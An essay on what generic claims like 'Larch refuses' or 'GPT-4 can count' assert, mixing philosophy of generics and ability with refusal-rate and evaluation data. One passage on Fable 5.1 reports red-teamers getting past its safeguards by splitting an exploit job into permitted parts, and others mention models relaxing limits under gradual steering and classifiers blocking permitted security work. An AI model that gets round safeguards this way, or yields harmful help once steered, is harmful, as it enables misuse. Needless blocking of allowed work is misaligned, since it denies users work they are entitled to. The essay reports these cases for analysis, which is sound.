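A listener who expects the property to be rare might have a Beta(1,9) prior, which has a mean of 1/10 and a density proportional to (1 − *x*)⁸. Multiplying by *x* gives *x*(1 − *x*)⁸, the shape of a Beta(2,9) distribution, whose mean is 2/11, or about 0.18. The same sentence leads one listener to expect two cases in three and another to expect fewer than one in five. In experiments, however, people often guess much higher figures for unfamiliar animals.

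Tessler and Goodman also model the speaker, who chooses between uttering the generic and staying silent. The generic is the better choice if it raises the probability the listener assigns to the actual prevalence, *x*. With a uniform threshold, it multiplies that probability by *x*/*m*, where *m* is the mean of the listener's prior, so speaking is better than silence whenever the actual prevalence is above the average the listener expected.

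This explains the difference between "ducks lay eggs" and "ducks are female." Suppose, in round numbers, that half the members lay eggs in one-fifth of animal kinds and none do in the others. The average rate across kinds is then 10%, and the 50% rate among ducks is five times that. But half the members of almost every kind are female, so a listener learns nothing new from "ducks are female."

For paperbacks, the prediction depends on what the listener compares books with. If the listener compares them with magazines and newspapers, few of which are paperbacks, the sentence is informative and should be acceptable. If the listener compares them with different types of book, most of which come mainly in paperback, the 80% figure is uninformative. The autism example is also a problem, because the human rate is above the average for mammals.

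According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the model predicts very accurately how strongly people endorse particular generics. It also allows danger to matter indirectly, because if people expect dangerous properties to be rare, even a low rate will exceed their expectations. The model can therefore cover many of Leslie's cases, but this flexibility makes the two accounts harder to tell apart by experiment.

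### An invented family under four accounts

These disagreements matter when versions of a model family behave differently. Suppose an invented family called Larch has four snapshots in service. The three old ones each refuse 90% of requests of a certain type. The new one refuses 20% but handles 95% of the traffic. Rival families refuse 10% of such requests on average. Is it true that "Larch refuses such requests"?

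Averaging over snapshots gives one answer:

(90% + 90% + 90% + 20%) ÷ 4 = 72.5%

Averaging over traffic gives another:

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 20% = 23.5%

Both calculations are correct. The average over snapshots describes a version picked at random from the catalogue, and the average over traffic describes a user request picked at random.

| Account | Counting snapshots: 72.5% | Counting traffic: 23.5% |
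|---|---|---|
| Cohen, absolute | True, unless people divide old from new | False |
| Cohen, relative | True | True |
| Leslie | Depends on the property | Depends on the property |
| Nickel | True if the old snapshots set the norm | False if the new snapshot sets the norm |
| Tessler and Goodman | Better than silence | Better than silence |

Even with an overall refusal rate of 72.5%, the absolute claim is false under Cohen's homogeneity requirement if people distinguish the old snapshots from the new one, because the new snapshot refuses less than half the time. The relative claim remains true, since the old snapshots' 90% and the new one's 20% are both above the rivals' 10%.

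On Leslie's account, neither average settles the matter. If caution distinguishes Larch from other assistants, refusing may be characteristic of it, and people could accept the claim at either rate. But when Larch doesn't refuse, it answers the user, which is a positive alternative, like being a hardback, and counts against the claim.

For Nickel, whether the claim is true depends on which snapshots are normal. If the old and new snapshots are all normal, the claim is false, just as "books are paperbacks" is. If only the old ones are normal, a defender of the claim still has to treat the occasions when they grant a request as abnormal, since they grant one in ten.

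In Tessler and Goodman's model, a listener who expects refusals at the rivals' rate of 10% should find the sentence informative at either rate, so we can't tell from the speaker's choice to say it which average the speaker used. After hearing it, a listener with the Beta(1,9) prior would expect refusals 18% of the time, which is below both averages. A listener with a uniform prior would expect 67%, which is close to the average over snapshots but nearly three times the average over traffic.

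The question under discussion can change the standard as well. The philosopher Rachel Sterken points out that "cats are black" seems to require all cats to be black if a parent is teaching a child what cats are, but some black cats are enough if a teacher has asked what colours cats come in. Sterken proposes that context determines the force of Gen, much as it determines what "that" refers to. On this view, "Larch refuses" could be a true answer to "Which assistants ever refuse this?" and a false one to "Which assistants can I rely on to refuse this?" Cohen asks how listeners would know which force a speaker intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the proposal may be too flexible, because "ravens are white" seems false whatever the speaker has in mind.

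### Small variants, off occasions and retired versions

A user may object that Larch readily answered such a request. This could be because the user was using a small variant, because the usual model behaved differently that time, or because the user remembers a version that is no longer in service.

A small variant is an atypical member of a model family, like a penguin among birds. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, use the example "birds can fly", which is true of sparrows and remains true as a generalisation despite penguins. Similarly, people may say that a family can write long programs even if its cheapest model can't. But few people know birds only from penguins, whereas many users may know a family only from the small model on its free service.

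Even a single model can depart from its usual behavior, because a deployment's output is partly random. An average refusal rate can't distinguish these off occasions from an atypical snapshot. The average is 90% if ten snapshots each refuse 90% of requests, and also if nine always refuse and one never does. Repeating a request would probably get a refusal from any snapshot in the first family, but never from the permissive snapshot in the second. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to repeat the request and record which snapshot answered.

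Cohen evaluates a generic over a stretch of time that includes the present, so whether retired versions still count depends partly on how long that stretch is. Suppose Larch's provider shuts down the three old snapshots. The refusal rate among the models still in service is then 20% by either method of counting. Cohen's absolute claim is now false by both methods, but his relative claim is still true. The average over snapshots has dropped by more than 50 percentage points, although no snapshot has changed its behaviour.

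### Evidence that generics don't state quantities

Cohen, Nickel, and Tessler and Goodman all analyse generics in terms of a quantity or threshold, but *Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues, 2026) supports Leslie's view that generics aren't quantifiers. The study compared thousands of human-written generic and quantified sentences, using the probabilities that language models assign to words as evidence of how people use these sentences. The probabilities reflected many known facts about the meaning of quantifiers, and they also showed differences between generics and their quantified counterparts. Abassy and colleagues summarise the conclusion as the claim that no single quantifier preserves a generic's meaning.

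*Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by four of the same researchers, shows how such a comparison can work. The researchers collected 2,873 sentences from web pages and Reddit comments. They put "all", "most", "some" or nothing in front of a sentence such as "tigers have stripes", and used three Mistral models to measure the surprisal of "stripes" in each version. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so a likelier word has a lower value. The version with the lowest surprisal is the best fit.

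The method usually recovered the quantifier that the writer had used. When the researchers allowed only the three quantifiers, "all" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40% of generics, and "some" for about 18%. Generics that express weak generalisations, like the one about ticks, may therefore be fairly common.

If the 2026 argument is right, the meaning of "Larch refuses" includes no percentage, so the averages of 72.5% and 23.5% would only be evidence for or against the claim. But even if no single English quantifier can express what the sentence means, it might still contain an unspoken quantifier whose force varies with context, as Sterken proposes.

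The conclusion also doesn't show which alternative is correct. One candidate is Liebesman's view that a generic attributes a property directly to a kind. Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Generic Excluded Middle*, argues against this view using sentences of the form "either *K*s are *F* or *K*s are not *F*", which should always be true if a kind simply has or lacks each property. But with the invented family, a speaker could reasonably reject both "Larch refuses such requests" and "Larch doesn't refuse such requests". Another candidate is Leslie's default theory. Kirkpatrick (2024), in *Are generics quantificational?*, observes that its critics have focused on the experimental evidence and paid little attention to the argument that generics can't be quantificational.

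It is also uncertain how much word probabilities reveal about meaning. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics* (2026) distinguishes properties that things have because of what they are from properties that are merely common among them. All the language models in that study were sensitive to prevalence, but only the largest reflected this distinction once the researchers controlled for prevalence and cue validity. Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models to rate generics and found that they favoured characteristic properties, as people do, but gave almost no extra weight to striking ones. Language models may therefore be a poor guide to sentences like "ticks carry Lyme disease", which are among the hardest for quantificational theories to explain.

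Family names raise a further difficulty because they are singular. The 2024 collection contains only sentences with plural subjects, such as "tigers have stripes". So does the group's much larger collection of 4.1 million sentences from websites and academic papers, described in *MGen* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2025). Neither collection includes sentences like "Claude refuses", which have a name as their subject.

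## What "can" claims assert

Adding "can" makes a claim about a model family easier to defend. Suppose a family is called Larch. "Larch writes working code" suggests that the family usually succeeds, but "Larch can write working code" might be true if one version has written one working program. The speaker may mean only that, or that a typical version writes working code reliably, or that Larch would write it with a suitable prompt and tools.

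These meanings require different evidence. One saved program proves that some version has succeeded. A tester has to repeat the task on several versions to show reliability. A claim that a model can succeed with suitable prompts and tools can be true even if every test so far has failed, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt.

Like "Larch refuses", the claim generalises over both versions and occasions, and "can" may weaken either generalisation. Suppose Larch's four snapshots each attempt the same number of problems, and the family succeeds in 30% of attempts. All four snapshots might have a success rate of 30%. Alternatively, three might succeed 10% of the time and the fourth 90%:

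(10% + 10% + 10% + 90%) ÷ 4 = 30%

The table counts a success rate of 80% or more as reliable.

| Claim | All four at 30% | Three at 10%, one at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Some snapshot has succeeded once | True | True |
| Every snapshot succeeds sometimes | True | True |
| Some snapshot succeeds reliably | False | True |
| A typical snapshot succeeds reliably | False | False |

It helps a user of the uneven family to know which snapshot is the good one. Choosing a snapshot makes no difference in the even family, but trying again might. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, while the chance that all ten succeed is about six in a million. Repetition helps only if the user can recognise a correct answer, for example by running the program, and it doesn't help if the model always solves the same 30% of the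 problems and never solves the rest.

### Ability and possibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player miles from a court and without a racket still has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability only when nothing prevents her from serving. "GPT-4 can write working code" normally ascribes a general ability. "GPT-4 can fix this bug now" ascribes a specific one, which a deployment lacks if it has no access to the faulty file.

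A natural theory of ability is that someone can do something if there is a possible situation of the relevant kind in which they do it. This explains how people can have abilities that they aren't using. The philosopher Anthony Kenny objected in 1975 that ability does not obey the logic of possibility. With ◊*A* for "*A* is possible", he considered two principles:

*A* → ◊*A*

◊(*A* or *B*) → (◊*A* or ◊*B*)

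According to the first principle, whatever happens is possible. But a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. A defender of the theory can give up this principle, since some logics of possibility don't include it.

The second principle is harder to give up. Someone with a shuffled pack of cards can draw a card that is red or black, but she can't draw a red one or a black one on request. If ability requires success in just one possible situation, she should have one of those two abilities, because in any situation where she draws a red or black card, she draws a red one or she draws a black one. Even the weakest standard logic of possibility includes this principle.

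Some philosophers reply that ability requires success in every situation in some set. The person with the cards draws a red or black card in all of them but a red card in only some, so this view correctly implies that the person has the ability to draw a red or black card but not the ability to draw a red one. However, a good golfer occasionally misses an easy putt, so a theory that requires success in every situation would imply that she can't make it.

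Kenny's darts player is a particular problem for claims about language models, because models usually generate text partly at random. A model may have at least a tiny chance of producing almost any short text, including a correct program. If "can" required only that success be possible, it would apply to a model that writes the program correctly once in a million attempts as well as to one that succeeds in 30% of them.

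A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time, just as someone drawing cards will get a red one about half the time. With four options, guessing is right about 25% of the time, so a 30% score is barely better than chance. The same score on five-digit multiplication would be far above chance.

### Ability as a generic

The linguist Rajesh Bhatt proposed in 1999 that "able to" has two meanings. "Sara was able to swim yesterday" can mean that she managed to swim, or that she had the ability. French speakers mark the difference with verb tense. "Sara a pu nager" is true only if she swam, while "Sara pouvait nager" can be true even if she didn't. Bhatt analyses the second meaning as "generally manages to", where a silent operator, Gen, supplies the "generally".

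This fits the way people report tests. "GPT-4 was able to solve the problem" normally describes one success, whereas "GPT-4 is able to solve such problems" generalises from it.

Bhatt's analysis has trouble with abilities that people never use. Many people are able to read *War and Peace* but never will, so they don't generally manage to read it. Maier's *Ability, modality, and genericity* (2018) keeps the generic operator but applies it to options, which are the actions open to someone in a particular situation. On his view, a person has the ability to do something if it is generally an option for them. A beginner who hits a hole-in-one had that option on that occasion but doesn't generally have it. A good golfer generally has the option of making an easy putt, so she has the ability even if she occasionally misses.

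Applied to a model family, Maier's proposal gives "GPT-4 can do *X*" a doubly generic form:

Gen *v*, *o* [*v* is a version of GPT-4 and *o* is an occasion for *v* to do *X*] [*X* is an option for *v* on *o*]

A claim that GPT-4 can do a task can be true even if nobody has ever given it that task. This is the right result, because users haven't tried most of the things a model can write.

The proposal gives no definite answer for the model that succeeds in 30% of attempts. Maier holds that people have the option of doing whatever they actually do, so success was an option in at least 30% of attempts. He doesn't define options in terms of possible situations, and his theory leaves open whether success was also an option in the failed attempts. If it was, the model has the ability. If it wasn't, the claim that the model can do the task is like "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which people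 accept although only a minority of mosquitoes carry it, and the dispute about exceptions to generics returns.

Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that a hidden generic operator explains the general meaning of "able". If it did, he argues, it should give "feasible" a general meaning too. But playing the piano isn't feasible for a pianist locked in a cell without a piano, even though she still has the general ability. This is a good objection to an account of how the words get their meaning, but general ability itself could still be a pattern across occasions.

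### Trying and prompting

An older tradition, going back to David Hume, explains ability by what would happen if someone tried. A person can swim across the river if she would succeed if she tried. The golfer who misses an easy putt is again a counterexample, because she had the ability but tried and failed. The philosopher Keith Lehrer described the reverse case, in which someone is so averse to red sweets that he can't bring himself to take one. He would succeed if he tried, yet he is unable to take one.

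Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, revise this account by adding a choice of means:

*S* can do *A* if there is a practically available action *B* such that, if *S* tried to do *B*, *S* would do *A*.

The golfer could have made the putt if, for example, she would have succeeded by aiming slightly to the right. Taking a red sweet isn't practically available to Lehrer's character, so the account correctly implies that he can't take one.

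It's debatable whether a language model tries to do anything, so it may seem odd to apply this to GPT-4. Mandelkern and colleagues face the same difficulty with "this elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds". They suggest the sentence means that enough normal people have an action available, such as loading the elevator and pressing a button, that would result in its carrying that weight. For GPT-4, the action would be writing a prompt, and the user would do the trying.

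Another of their examples shows why it matters who writes the prompt. A plane is going down, and one of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot. Lizzie doesn't know which one, so the crew would rightly blame her if she told them "I can turn it on". But a bystander who knows it is the seventh button could truthfully say that Lizzie can, because she only has to press it. Mandelkern and colleagues call the first reading of "can" subjective and the second objective. If only one wording in a hundred gets GPT-4 to solve a problem, an expert who has found that wording can say "GPT-4 can solve this", although most users would not get a solution.

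For general abilities, they require that the person could succeed in "a suitable proportion" of normal situations, which depends on the context. The basketball player Stephen Curry can make a very difficult shot even if he misses half the time. By this standard, a 30% success rate might be enough for a mathematical problem that most experts can't solve, but not for adding two prices. A similar theory by Romy Jaster requires success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which someone intends to act. Neither theory specifies a percentage.

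The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the account is incomplete because the idea of a practically available action is itself close to the idea of ability. This is a serious gap in a philosophical definition, but a tester can fill it for a particular claim by listing the prompts, tools and number of attempts allowed.

A 30% success rate means something different for a single attempt. In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) says that if a player makes 10% of her free throws, there is intuitively a 10% chance that she can make the next one. Similarly, there is a 30% chance that the model can solve the next problem. Mandelkern takes the free-throw intuition as evidence that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it on that occasion, even if by luck. He accepts that one success doesn't establish a general ability, and most claims about model families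 ascribe general abilities.

### Counting mangoes

Even if we agreed on how high a success rate must be, we still couldn't settle whether a model can do something, because the rate depends on details that seem irrelevant. Ball, Chen and Herley tested this in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) by giving GPT-4 simple tasks such as counting and multiplication. The scores are now out of date, but the methodological problem still applies.

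In the counting task, the researchers gave GPT-4 a list made up of two words, such as "mango" and "peach", repeated in random order, and asked how many times the first of the two words appeared. They then made three changes, one at a time. They put the list before the question instead of after it, replaced the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", and raised the probability that each item was "mango" from 50% to 70%. They ran 500 trials for each combination of condition and list length, with a new list each time.

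| Condition | Correct with 10 items | Correct with 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.0% | 48.2% |
| Reworded, with the list first | 96.6% | 76.2% |
| Airedale and aspidistra | 91.2% | 29.6% |
| 70% mangoes | 70.2% | 30.8% |

Rewording the question raised the number of correct answers for ten-item lists from 445 to 483 out of 500. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about six times in a million. The new pair of words made no significant difference with ten items, but with twenty it reduced the score by almost 19 percentage points. A tester who checked only ten-item lists would have wrongly concluded that the choice of word pair didn't matter.

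Multiplication showed similar effects. GPT-4 was right 80% of the time when the four-digit number came before the two-digit number, and 69% when it came after. A person who can do one of these problems can normally do the other.

Ball and colleagues decline to give a yes-or-no answer to whether language models can count, because the results vary too much with the phrasing. They regard each score as specific to its experimental setup. But in describing that setup, they identify the model only as GPT-4, without a snapshot, and give two different values, 0.7 and 0.9, for the setting that controls randomness. They did publish the responses with their metadata.

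### The fixed-effect fallacy

Ball and colleagues connect their results to a mistake that the psychologist Herbert Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Suppose that people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter tests many people on some nouns and verbs and finds that they spell the nouns better. Another uses different words and finds the opposite. Both results may be statistically significant and correct for the words tested. The mistake is to generalise either result to all nouns and verbs, as if the choice of words made no difference.

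Statisticians call an effect fixed if it is the same throughout the population, and random if it varies. In the counting experiment, the wording had a random effect, but someone who tests a single wording and reports that "GPT-4 can count" treats it as fixed. The usual margin of error conceals the problem:

±1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

For a success rate *p* of 48.2% and *N* = 500 trials, the formula gives a margin of about ±4.4 percentage points. Yet rewording the question changed the score by 28 points. The formula covers only the variation between lists, so more trials with the same wording would shrink the margin without making the general claim more reliable.

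A claim about a whole family generalises over versions as well. If a tester picks versions and wordings at random, and their effects simply add up, the uncertainty of the average is roughly:

variance ≈ σ²ᵥ/*V* + σ²ᵤ/*W* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*

*V* is the number of versions and *W* the number of wordings. σ²ᵥ and σ²ᵤ measure how much success varies between versions and between wordings. With one version and one wording, adding trials reduces only the last term. Spreading the same number of trials over several versions and wordings gives better support for a claim about the family.

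The effect may be smaller for other tasks. Ball and colleagues point out that counting and sorting may be especially hard for this type of model, and that their prompts didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. Even so, they argue that anyone should show this source of error is negligible for a given task before ignoring it.

### Success rates and test software in 2026

More recent models are far more capable, but "can" is no clearer when people apply it to them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. So "Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks that take a person almost five hours" is reasonable if success half the time is enough, but a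 user who needs success four times in five is limited to tasks about a tenth as long. At 30% success, the horizon would be longer than at 50%.

The measurement depends on the tasks as well as the model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported 320 minutes at 50% success for the same model on a revised set of tasks, half an hour more than before. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

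The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can make a larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a test consisting of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. On September 3, 2026, its publisher, the ARC Prize Foundation, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it has available while it works.

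The foundation treats the lower score as the one for comparing models, which is sensible because a comparison should give every model the same equipment. For a customer whose product includes OpenAI's features, the higher score may be more relevant. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits this case. Narrow abilities depend only on a person's internal constitution, while wide abilities also depend on the surroundings. Two deployments of one snapshot have the same weights and so the same narrow abilities, but better software can give one of them wide abilities that the other lacks.

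### Why "can't" is harder to prove

If "GPT-4 can do *X*" means that some version does it on some occasion, "GPT-4 can't do *X*" means that no version ever does. One success refutes the negative claim, but no finite number of failures proves it, because another version, prompt or attempt might succeed.

Testers can easily stop too soon. A model with a 30% success rate fails three independent attempts in a row about 34% of the time. It fails ten in a row only about 3% of the time, but even ten failures don't show that success is impossible.

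When Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply two five-digit numbers, it got none right. With 500 failures in 500 trials, the usual 95% confidence limit for the success rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

Success under those conditions was therefore rare at best. But the limit applies only to the model and prompt tested, and the researchers acknowledge that step-by-step reasoning or a plug-in might have improved the results.

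Boylan's *Abilities and success* (2019) states two principles that help explain the asymmetry: if someone did something, they were able to do it then, and if someone can't do something, they won't do it. Boylan's *Does Success Entail Ability?* (2021) defends both but rejects the more general principle that success entails ability. Mandelkern accepts that principle for specific abilities, and notes that it sounds odd to say that a child "might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but she can't hit the bullseye".

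If "can" means "can reliably", the asymmetry mostly disappears. One success doesn't refute "GPT-4 can't do this reliably", and many failures can be strong evidence for it. GPT-4 multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly in 16 of 500 trials (3.2%). "GPT-4 can't multiply four-digit numbers" is therefore false if it means "never succeeds", and well supported for that setup if it means "isn't reliable".

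Konstantine Arkoudas titled a 2023 paper *GPT-4 Can't Reason*. According to Ball and colleagues, he discussed deductive problems with GPT-4, which often contradicted itself after a wrong answer. They regard such conversations as weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Repeated failures can still show that a model is unreliable, but the title contains no limit on the version, the prompt or the kind of reasoning. It therefore covers even GPT-4 versions that didn't exist when Arkoudas ran his tests. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 did far better than guessing on Kirkpatrick and Sterken's reasoning problems. Someone could defend the title by denying that correct answers show reasoning, but the dispute would then be about the meaning of "reason".

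People sometimes say "can't" about things they are able to do but have ruled out. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine John declining a dinner invitation with "I'm not able to go; I'm going to a movie." He would get to the dinner if he tried, but he doesn't treat going as an available action because he has decided against it. His friend can reasonably answer that John is able to come if he skips the movie. When an assistant replies "I can't help with that", the reason may likewise be a rule and not a lack of ability. If the user rewords the request and gets a good answer, the model had the ability, but the rule may still be in force.

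## What "refuses" claims assert

A user who reads "I can't help with that" has seen one refusal. "Claude refuses to help with that" claims more, because it is a habitual, a sentence that describes a general pattern of behavior, like "Mary smokes". Mary is still a smoker if she turns down a cigarette at a party, and the claim about Claude may likewise still be true if Claude helps on one occasion.

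A habitual also has to describe more than a coincidence. Cohen points out that "Supreme Court judges have prime Social Security numbers" would be false even if every judge on the US Supreme Court happened to have one. Similarly, if Claude has received three requests in Welsh and refused each for a reason unrelated to the language, "Claude refuses requests in Welsh" is still false, because nothing suggests that it would refuse a fourth.

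### Which requests, how often and from whom

In the analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a "when" clause can supply the condition for the silent operator Gen. "Claude refuses when someone asks for malware" then has this form:

Gen *s* [*s* is a situation in which someone asks Claude for malware] [Claude refuses in *s*]

Speakers often leave out the "when" clause, and the missing condition can be hard to guess. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users of Claude Fable 5.1 may search for software vulnerabilities but may not develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model adds that Fable may search source code, but its safeguards block searches of compiled programs because attackers use that technique more than defenders do. "Fable 5.1 refuses to look for vulnerabilities" is therefore true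 for compiled programs but false for source code.

Whether Fable refuses a task also depends on how the user divides it up. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable's safeguards, spent about 74 hours on the work and sent more than 6,500 requests. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim of building an exploit. In ten sessions, the testers got further by splitting the job into parts that Anthropic's policy allows, which Fable helped with. Four of these sessions ended with a working exploit, though a second, weaker model had to supply the critical steps.

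How often a model refuses can be measured per request or per conversation. In Anthropic's child safety tests, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.90% of single harmful requests through the API, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 84% of longer conversations. Some gap is expected, because a model that handles each request correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, gets through ten in a row without a mistake only 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. The conversations were also harder, because a simulated user gradually steered the model towards harm. In other subject areas, Anthropic's reviewers saw the model sometimes relax a limit it had already set.

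A model can respond differently to the same request depending on who sends it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If one of these users reports that "Astra refuses this", the report may be correct even if a colleague gets an answer to the same request.

### Patterns and rules

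"Bishops move diagonally" states a rule of chess. A child who pushes a bishop straight ahead breaks the rule but doesn't make the sentence false. "Mary smokes" describes a pattern in Mary's behavior. Some sentences can be read either way, as Cohen argued against Carlson using the example of a supermarket whose cashiers keep charging the old price after the price changes.

"Claude refuses to write malware" can also be read as a pattern, meaning that Claude mostly declines such requests, or as a rule, meaning that Anthropic intends Claude to decline them.

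A few extra words can show which reading a speaker has in mind. According to Cohen, "actually" and "in fact" signal that the sentence describes a pattern. "Usually" has a similar effect, because a rule that someone should usually do something would be strange. "Claude is supposed to refuse" can only state a rule. With ordinary nouns, the choice between singular and plural sometimes helps too. Noel Burton-Roberts noticed in 1977 that "a gentleman opens doors for ladies" states a norm of behaviour, while "gentlemen open doors for ladies" may just describe what gentlemen do. Since "Claude" is a name, speakers don't have this choice, and "Claude refuses" stays ambiguous.

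A single compliant answer affects the two readings differently. Suppose a listener is undecided whether the pattern is that the model refuses 95% of malware requests or 50%. If the model then writes some malware, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of ten, because a compliant answer has a 5% chance at the higher rate and a 50% chance at the lower one. A refusal shifts the odds back by a factor of only 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, so it takes four refusals to outweigh one compliant answer (1.9³ ≈ 7 and 1.9⁴ ≈ 13).

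The rule may still be in force even if the model complies with the request. The listener can check the company's policy and what the company does when the model breaks it. Before releasing Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic found that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief. Anthropic called such statements undesirable and added an instruction to the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer website, to steer the model away from them. This is good evidence that there was a rule and that the model had broken it. If a company did nothing despite knowing that its model broke a rule every time, people could reasonably doubt that the rule was still in force.

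A rule can also exist before anyone has tested it. Cohen's example is the claim that a club's members help each other in emergencies, which may be true even if no emergency has ever happened. "Claude refuses to help design a new virus" could likewise be true on the day a model is released, before any user has asked.

A pattern can also exist without a rule. Anthropic's classifiers, which screen exchanges for prohibited content, block some harmless cybersecurity work that they aren't intended to block. A programmer who keeps running into these blocks can truthfully say that Fable refuses such work, although Anthropic's policy allows it.

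The comparison with chess has a limit. If a player moves a bishop straight ahead, the opponent can make the player take it back, but a language model's forbidden answer can't be taken back once it has reached the user. A school that wants to know whether an assistant is safe for its pupils therefore needs evidence of how consistently the assistant refuses, since the company's rule is only a reason to expect that it will.

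### The weights and the safeguards around them

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Anthropic describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", and the system card confirms that their weights are identical. Fable is generally available. Mythos has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted people and organisations.

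When a user asks Fable 5.1 to write an exploit, a classifier flags the request, and on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Fable therefore performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Fable's weights are far more capable with the safeguards off. Anthropic tested them, under the name Mythos 5.1, on known flaws in the Firefox 147 browser with some of the browser's defences removed, and found that they produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts.

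"Fable 5.1 refuses to write exploits" is thus a claim about a deployment, so an exploit written by Mythos is not a counterexample. "Refuses" is also a loose description, because the classifier stops Fable from answering whether or not Fable itself would have refused, and the user may still get help from Opus. Users might therefore describe the same exchange as Fable refusing or as Claude helping.

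Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested that model on other harmful requests without its production classifiers, and uses the two names interchangeably for those tests. Refusals in those tests come from the weights or, on claude.ai, from the weights and the system prompt.

A tester can find out whether a refusal comes from the weights by removing the outer safeguards and repeating the request. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme that gives approved security specialists wider access to its models. OpenAI measured how many advanced cybersecurity requests, such as requests to bypass a login system, each model would complete.

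| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the usual system safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without them (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

Removing the system safeguards made almost no difference to Sol, so its refusals of these requests must come mainly from the trained model. To change how the model responds, OpenAI trained a new one, GPT-5.6-Cyber, from Sol. In one published example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts Chrome's cookies.

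This was an internal test of requests at the most sensitive end of security work, so it doesn't show that Sol's system safeguards are useless. OpenAI says the safeguards also block legitimate defensive work, which the approved specialists can do once the safeguards are removed. The claim "GPT-5.6 refuses because of its filters" may be true of that work but not of the requests in the table.

GPT-6 Astra combines both kinds of refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes refusals trained into the model, with system-level classifiers as a further layer. Campus Technology reported in *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) that the public version reviews and patches code but, according to OpenAI, will refuse advanced requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers more capable access first, then widen it through Daybreak.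 "Astra refuses to write exploits" is therefore a claim about the public deployment. People with wider access may still get some refusals, as they did with Sol, if OpenAI removes only the classifiers.

### Refusal rates of successive versions

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives test results for that model, its predecessor, Fable 5, and two other recent models. The test consists of single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran it through the API without a system prompt, and again with the claude.ai system prompt. The score is the share of requests where the response did not facilitate the harm.

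| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |

These figures are close to refusal rates but not identical. A response that steers the user towards something safe counts as harmless even if it contains no refusal. Some responses that do contain a refusal are still graded as harmful. When asked for the dose of an injected drug, Fable 5.1 declined to name it but then described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades strictly and flagged many responses for such details, even when the responses discouraged drug use.

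Through the API, the share of harmful responses rose from 3.06% (±0.21 percentage points) for Fable 5 to 5.33% (±0.73) for Fable 5.1, a difference larger than the margins of error. On claude.ai, the shares were 0.46% and 0.47%, a difference well within the margin of error. The API results therefore support the claim "The new Fable is less likely to turn down harmful requests," but the claude.ai results don't.

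The system prompt affected the score more than the version did. It raised Fable 5.1's score by 4.86 percentage points, while the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 lowered the API score by 2.27 points. The system prompt also changed the ranking. Fable 5.1 had the worst score of the four models through the API, but did better than both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on claude.ai.

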